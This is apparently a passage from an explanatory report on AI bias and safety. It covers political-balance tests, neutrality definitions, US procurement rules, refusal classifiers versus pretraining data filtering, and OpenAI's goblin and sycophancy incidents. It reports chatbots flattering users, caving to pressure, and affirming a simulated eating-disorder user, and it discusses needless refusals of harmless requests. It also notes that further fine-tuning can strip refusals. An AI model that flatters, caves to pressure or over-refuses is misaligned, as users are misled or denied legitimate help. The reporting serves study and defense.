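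OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post had asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context.

### Why the tests disagree

A blogger on the forum LessWrong repeated the Post's test in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removing its conditions one after another. The table shows the share of left-only answers.

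| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit mattered because 30 words leave little room for a second side. The other instructions also mattered, perhaps because one called the answer an "essay", and essays often argue for one side. However, the evidence for that explanation was within the margin of error.

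In the last row, the questions change instead of the prompt. The Post's list included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and a model that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning. The blogger kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. Changing the prompt accounts for GPT-5.5's fall from 80% to 34%, and dropping questions accounts for the rest of the fall.

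Grading also affects the result, because the Post's method counts an answer as balanced even if it mentions both sides and then endorses one. When the blogger had two newer models apply stricter criteria, they rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of center, most of them moderately so, even without the system prompt and the fringe questions. They rated 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers even-handed and 16% center-left. The Post's figure thus exaggerates how one-sided ChatGPT's ordinary answers are, but the lean it detected is real. GPT-5.5 seems to offset part of that lean when it has room for a longer answer. The short format is still relevant because people do ask chatbots for one-sentence answers.

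A chatbot's political balance can also change over a long conversation. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, had a model play users with strong political views who pressed a chatbot for 26 to 30 messages. Four other models judged whether the chatbot avoided taking sides, echoing loaded language or giving in to pressure. In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro first told a simulated Democratic nurse that there was no universally accepted answer on whether Biden's or Trump's economy was better, but by its twelfth turn it was telling her she was "absolutely right".

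The next table compares three tests. The paired-prompts scores come from an outside run that also included Claude Opus 4.7, the predecessor of the Claude model in the other two columns.

| Model | Left-only answers, Post | Even-handedness, paired prompts | Checks passed, Vetto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (4.7 for paired prompts) | 43% | 90% | 57% |

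Gemini did best in the first two columns and worst in the third, while Grok did worst on paired prompts and best under pressure. These results can all be correct because writing equally good essays for two parties, answering a policy question briefly and resisting an angry user are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

Political quizzes, an older kind of test, also give unstable results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the language of the questions, their wording and the answer format can all shift a model's position, so a single run is not enough. Both companies' published results mainly concern US politics, and OpenAI's detailed results cover only English.

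### Prompting compared with training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how a system prompt and a change in training each affect political balance. They paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded ones, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. One score measured how directly and fully the model helped. The other, sentiment consistency, measured whether it used the same tone, framing and skepticism for both sides.

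The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's public system prompt. They also trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for consistency.

| Model | Helpfulness | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no system prompt | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with system prompt | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 51.6% | 20.9% |
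| Qwen3-14B, after training | 95.1% | 61.5% |

The system prompt raised Claude's consistency score and lowered its helpfulness score by about the same amount, while training raised both scores. Part of the drop in helpfulness comes from how Phan and colleagues define it. They mark down hedged answers to one-sided requests, whereas Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to present several perspectives.

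Training avoided the trade-off because of how the reward was designed. Half of the prompts asked about a topic. For each of these, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. Gemini then judged where each new answer fell between the two and how useful it was. The reward is the product of a balance score, which peaks at 4 in the middle and falls to 1 at either end, and a usefulness score of 0, 1 or 3. A balanced, substantive answer scores 4 × 3 = 12, a balanced but noncommittal one scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a useful but strongly slanted one scores 1 × 3 = 3. The other half of the prompts asked how good or bad a position was, and for these the reward favored direct help.

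The effects extended beyond the training task. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which use different templates, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. When the researchers made Qwen choose between US policies, its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden is at −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney is at 9.5. Training for balanced language also made the model's policy choices less left-leaning, though they remained well to the left.

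The comparison between prompting and training is imperfect because it involves two different models. Phan and colleagues did not report Qwen's scores with Anthropic's instructions, and they could not retrain Claude. Their main test closely resembles the training objective, so the 95.1% result on it is less impressive than the result on Anthropic's prompts. If one of Gemini's two slanted answers is more slanted than the other, the trained model will learn the wrong midpoint.

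Fine-tuning can change a model's political scores even when the training data isn't political. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning moved models' scores on a popular political quiz, but whether the data were political made no distinct difference. Before crediting a new score to balanced training data, a developer therefore needs to compare it with the score after training on unrelated data.

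### What counts as a balanced answer

All these tests assume some idea of balance. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes maximum equal approval, which means giving the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. It rejects defining a balanced answer as one that doesn't change anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

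*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the definition precise. The definition first excludes every answer for which some alternative raises one side's average approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, it selects the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval of that answer. Without the first step, an answer that both sides dislike equally could be chosen, because its gap is zero.

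In one study, 7,434 Americans rated answers about 20 disputed issues on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which model wrote them. For the balanced answers, GPT-5.4 was instructed to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
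| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answer and GPT's balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01, but both sides prefer GPT's balanced answer, which came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. An instruction about format cut GPT's gap from 0.12 to 0.01 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03. This is good evidence that an output constraint can be enough when the goal is a fair answer to a direct question. Earlier research supports this. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that voters of both parties saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

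Critics object that some questions don't have two respectable sides. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying, "There are not two sides of this coin." The Decoder argues that asking a chatbot to present a right-leaning position that conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights amounts to treating facts or rights as relative. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest.

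Stray and colleagues limit their study to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to disapprove of misleading arguments and so push answers toward the truth, but they haven't tested this. They would include a position when enough people hold it, so a popular falsehood could still qualify.

Others think neutrality is unattainable. Schaul reports that many scholars think a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group the same weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. Neither reply shows that equal approval is neutral in every sense. They also argue on practical grounds that a source both sides trust is better than separate sources for each side,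 and a developer can accept that argument without settling whether neutrality is possible.

### What US procurement rules require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, and cites image errors like Gemini's as a reason for the policy. The order requires these models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

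The order therefore regulates outputs, but it regulates causes only when they are intentional. A political lean that a model picked up by accident from web text could violate the requirement that tools be neutral without violating the ban on encoding judgments. Vendors can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and under the order, officials should avoid requiring disclosure of a model's weights where practicable.

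*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, turns the order into contracting guidance. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and obtain a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a channel for reporting biased outputs. They may also ask about training, system prompts, content filters and bias tests, such as tests using paired prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no passing score and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a policy letter on applying the principles to its purchases.

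The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, may adopt a stricter rule. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a draft the agency published in June 2026, with public comments due by August 3. An earlier draft required contractors to make commercial efforts toward unbiased AI, while this one requires them to "ensure" it. The new draft lists possible causes of bias, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, but the government would check compliance by running unannounced automated tests on outputs, and it need not disclose the benchmarks in advance. The choice of benchmark could decide whether a model passes, since GPT-5.5 looks balanced on paired prompts but heavily left-leaning in 30-word answers.

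## Refusing dangerous requests or leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model that can help design a vaccine also has some of the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous. This knowledge gives it an ability it can use when asked, whereas biases in hiring or politics are tendencies that appear whether or not anyone asks for them. Developers can still correct either the output, with a refusal rule that makes the system decline a class of requests, or the cause, by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

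### How refusal rules work

A developer can train a model to recognize and refuse dangerous requests. After the model has learned from its main body of text, the developer trains it on example requests, some paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining the dangerous ones.

The other option is a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks the exchange if its danger score passes a threshold. Many developers combine the two options. They can make a classifier stricter or looser without changing the model, and they can turn it off for users they have vetted, such as a biosecurity lab.

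Both kinds of rule restrict how a model uses dangerous knowledge but don't remove that knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that these safeguards "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". Further training can weaken refusals and make the dangerous ability available again.

### Training a model without threat-related biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning the knowledge at all. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. Their filter had two stages:

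1. **Keywords.** A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which was true of about 92% of them.
2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained to tell threat-related biology from general biology, read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

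The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keywords flagged. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, which lowered the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

The team tested the models on a public multiple-choice exam about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected by chance, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The team saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

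Circuit breaking is a safeguard added to a finished model that scrambles the internal activity dangerous text produces. At first it performed about as well as filtering, doing better on multiple choice and worse in the harder format.

Filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training on threat-related text as the safeguards added after training did. The filtered models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the team trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, much as a business might train a model on its own documents. The filtered models' scores on threat-related biology did not change.

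O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expect good data on real threats to be harder to obtain than computing time.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract came with the question. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned. Circuit breaking was better at preventing models from using supplied information, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, though no combination worked in every test. Teaching the models false biology didn't help and often raised the filtered models' exam scores, perhaps because the false documents still familiarized them with the subject.

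### Other filtering experiments

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since random guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly.

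The effect may be smaller partly because the Anthropic team picked a threshold that spared harmless knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Harmful text was also harder to recognize than it seemed. The classifier that did best on invented documents was unreliable on real ones. When the team added it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the harmful test than a model with no filter.

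Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models. In one, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. When only the words and phrases were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both filters set larger models back by a larger factor. Removing only words and phrases also left the model near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse at biology.

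Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else.

Roland and colleagues also proposed a method, GRAM, that avoids training a separate model for each group of users. It adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and directs most of the learning from virology papers, for example, into the virology module. Deleting that module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, though the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. A developer could keep the module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else, and a single training run with four modules yields 16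 combinations of kept and deleted modules. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

All these models are tiny by commercial standards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried partial filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters that it released in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming material.

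Moonshot then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, in a controlled environment.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it canceled only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3.

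Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower goal than making the model ignorant of hacking. The result is defensible by that standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot measured a rival open model from DeepSeek at 85.7% and says the best closed models are stronger still.

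The experiment is also weak evidence of what filtering the training data from the start would have done. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

The result may be weak because hacking depends more on general skill than on specific facts. To attack a program, a model has to read code, find errors, guess what went wrong and try again, all of which it can learn from ordinary programming. Some of the knowledge behind a biological threat is more like a list of experimental results, which a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. If this is right, a developer can remove the dangerous facts and still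 have a model that is good at biology, but removing hacking skill would also make the model worse at programming.

The Kimi figures fit this explanation. The released model, trained without the security material, had a solve rate 48 points higher than K3's. The gain must have come from general training or from security material that the filter missed.

A small experiment by Roland and colleagues is also consistent with this. They trained a model on children's stories, leaving out those about a deadline or time limit. The model still predicted the omitted stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because those stories used much the same language as the rest. Rathi and Radford's corresponding figure for medicine was one 7,000th. The two studies used different models and calculated the figures differently, so only the size of the contrast is informative.

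This interpretation still needs testing, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, while the biology studies filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's test required the model to complete a practical task, while most of the biology results come from multiple-choice questions. Some evidence also points the other way. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers from the start of training, and their models became much worse at predicting such papers, though predicting a paper about security is not the same as breaking into a program.

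A fairer test would train three models from scratch: one without security material, one without threat-related biology, and one with both. Researchers would test each model on practical tasks in both fields, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. If filtering lowered performance on hacking tasks as much as on biology tasks, the explanation would be wrong. The two fields may also not differ so clearly, since laboratory work takes general skill too and some software attacks depend on an obscure fact.

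### Needless refusals and lost knowledge

Refusal rules and training-data filters both make mistakes, but the mistakes affect different people. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would come from people who work on related topics, such as virologists and security engineers. Raising the classifier's threshold for blocking would stop fewer harmless requests but let more dangerous ones through.

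Users can see a needless refusal and complain, as they did when Gemini would not draw white couples. The developer can then adjust the rule. When a filter removes knowledge from training, the loss is harder to notice and reverse. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false answers to medical questions instead of indicating that they lacked the knowledge. Restoring the knowledge takes more training, and the users who need it most may be researchers working on defenses.

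Filtering doesn't eliminate refusals either, because developers would usually rather have a filtered model decline a question than invent an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in needless refusals.

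They suggest that the second model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why the finer filter left models poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to allow one and refuse the other would have trouble.

### Models that anyone can download

The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because knowledge the model never acquired needs no safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request, suspend accounts and update its classifier when it finds a gap. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the classifier. The download does include trained-in refusals, but the developer can't repair them if they later weaken. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded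 it, and the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking ability of open models.

At least one large American company has acted on this reasoning. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It is hard to judge how much this achieved. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies reveal little about this stage of training.

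Filtering is less useful for a hosted model, because its developer can rely on classifiers outside the model and many legitimate users may need the knowledge. Still, the two approaches can work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive information only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information it is given, which is a weakness in an open model, would then be useful.

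### Abilities and tendencies

Like refusal rules, rules against leans affect outputs only while they apply, as with Meta's housing ads. The good results from filtering out dangerous knowledge are harder to reproduce with leans. A fact may appear in a few thousand documents that a developer can find and delete, whereas a lean can come from proportions across the whole collection. No particular set of pictures makes an image generator draw nurses as women, and deleting every picture of a nurse would leave it unable to draw one.

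O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. In some tests, those models were easier to provoke into harmful output than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive and may have to understand abuse to avoid it. By the same reasoning, a hiring model trained without sexist text could still favor one gender, and might be worse at recognizing when it did so. Filtering can still help with a tendency when the developer knows which examples reward it, as with the human preference data that shape a chatbot's style.

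Abilities and tendencies also call for different measurements. To show that a model has an ability, a tester needs only one clear success that luck can't explain. The most informative tests are therefore those that try hardest to draw the ability out, including retraining the model to see how fast it returns. A tendency is a rate, so a tester has to measure it over many ordinary requests. A model could pass every test for missing knowledge and still give heavily skewed answers to those requests.

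## ChatGPT's goblins and flattery: two faults traced to rewards

A developer who knows which reward produced a tendency can change that reward, but tendencies often become noticeable only after release. OpenAI has published accounts of two such faults in ChatGPT. In one, its models kept mentioning goblins, and in the other, an update made the chatbot flatter users. Both times, OpenAI added instructions as a stopgap and traced the fault to how it had rewarded the model in training.

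### Goblins in the metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed, because both words were still rare.

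GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more often. This time OpenAI noticed that the mentions were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of ChatGPT's other responses. Still, a third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy.

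The prompt could explain some of the whimsy, but not why it grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

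### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, though from a much lower starting point. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI describes a loop:

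1. A reward favors playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model starts to use the word more often.
4. Developers put some of the model's answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on that data makes the word more common still.

The last step can increase mentions of goblins without rewarding them. Suppose 1% of ordinary answers mention a creature, but 3% of the highest-scoring ones do. If developers choose training examples by score, the next model learns to imitate answers that mention creatures three times as often as ordinary ones.

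OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

### A list of animals in Codex's instructions

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. It also removed the training reward that favored goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction against them.

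Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction, which told the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the request. The instruction appeared twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

The list is long because the habit was broader than any one word. If OpenAI had banned only "goblin", the model could still have written "gremlin", and the phrase "other animals or creatures" covers any that OpenAI had not yet noticed. The exception for relevant creatures is needed because a programmer may be writing a game about trolls. As with Gemini's pictures of people, the rule works only if the model can judge when it applies.

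The instruction also works only where someone has added it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins in its instructions. People who used GPT-5.5 through other services might never have had the instruction. LM Arena, which lets users compare models, had no such rule and confirmed from its own traffic that the model tended to mention goblins, according to the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Gizmodo described a Google employee's chat logs, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 in a different program wrote "goblin" several times in one day.

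### Whether the habit has gone

ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins in early May 2026. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists eight from one long conversation about a presentation, including a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer responded with another prompt, adding "don't mention goblins" to the custom instructions that each user can set.

OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.6 and later models without the faulty reward and on filtered data, but no counts for these models appear to be public, so it is unclear how well the upstream correction worked.

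A quick test could easily give the wrong answer. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an hour of testing with short, direct questions. Asked ten times for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and never "goblin", while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The blogger took these results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback, but OpenAI later traced it to a reward. The reported goblins were mostly metaphors in technical work and long conversations, so a useful test would have to count them there.

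The same experiment suggests that the Codex prompt may have had side effects. The blogger asked GPT-5.5 ten times whether goblins are good or bad. It answered "bad" every time without a system prompt and "good" every time with the Codex prompt. That prompt contains thousands of other words, so the line about goblins may not have caused the change.

### How well the evidence identifies the cause

OpenAI's evidence fits its explanation but does not show that the reward favored creature words themselves. The audit compared answers that probably differed in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is likely to be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. A better test would replace "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and score it again. OpenAI also reported how many datasets showed a preference for creature words, but not how large the preference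 was.

The matching rise with and without the Nerdy prompt could have happened because the habit transferred, or because something else, such as fine-tuning data already full of creatures, raised both rates. OpenAI could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward. It has published no such comparison, though researchers have reproduced a goblin habit in controlled experiments.

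Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this is weak evidence about the cause. If Nerdy produced two-thirds of the mentions, switching it off would remove nearly that many without any change to the model's weights. The increase in GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence because it shows that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. The model could plausibly have learned it from the creatures in the fine-tuning data, but OpenAI did not say what share of the data contained them or test a version of GPT-5.5 trained without them.

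The reward probably amplified a habit that already existed. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched old ChatGPT chats, found "gremlin" in November 2024 and "goblin" in March 2025. OpenAI was still promising users a choice of personalities a month later, so a reward for the Nerdy personality is unlikely to explain those early mentions. One person's logs cannot show that the words were unusually common, but OpenAI also says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

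### The flattering update of April 2025

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, caused a more serious incident a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

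The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, more recent data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could favor flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

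The weight given to each signal can decide which kind of answer training reinforces. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. The frank answer scores higher overall as long as user feedback makes up less than 37.5% of the total weight. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

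OpenAI's evidence is weaker here than in the goblin case. It called its explanation an early assessment, said that each change "may have played a part", and published no audit of the scores. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research gives memory a larger role. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of five models in which context from earlier interactions made four more agreeable. A condensed user profile stored in the model's memory had the greatest effect.

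### Why the tests missed it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

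The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also score well on a test that measures approval. Usage figures have a similar weakness. In experiments by Cheng et al. (2026), people who discussed real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model.

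### A prompt on Sunday and a rollback on Monday

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The new prompt thus had to last only a day or two, while the instruction in Codex had to last until OpenAI trained a replacement for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published no measurements of how well either worked.

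A rollback was possible because the flattery had grown sharply in a single update and a better version was still available. Rolling back would have been a poor remedy for the goblins, which built up over several models. OpenAI would have had to return to a model older than GPT-5.1 and give up months of unrelated improvements.

The rewards also needed different fixes. Goblins served no purpose, so OpenAI could delete the reward that favored them, along with the personality that reward was meant to support. User feedback is harder to give up, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

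OpenAI also changed its release process. It began adding tests for sycophancy, committed to blocking launches over problems such as personality or deception even when A/B tests look good, and planned an early trial for volunteers. These changes would not necessarily have caught the goblins, since a test for sycophancy does not measure how often a model mentions creatures. Another measure OpenAI announced was a choice of default personalities, and Nerdy later became one of the options.

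ChatGPT's goblins were much easier to trace than its flattery, because researchers can search for the word "goblin" and compare the rewards for answers with and without it. No single word identifies flattery, so a person or another model has to read each answer and decide whether the praise was deserved, and the result depends on who judges and by what standard.

### Flattery in newer models

OpenAI's own figures show much less sycophancy after GPT-4o. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, also found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o when it tested them through the chat interface, though updated models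 still behaved badly at substantial rates. When the audit tested one model twice through the same programming interface, two months apart, the model's behavior reversed completely, so a result for a named model may soon be out of date.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to measure sycophancy in about 38,000 real chats from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against its answers and 9% when they did not.

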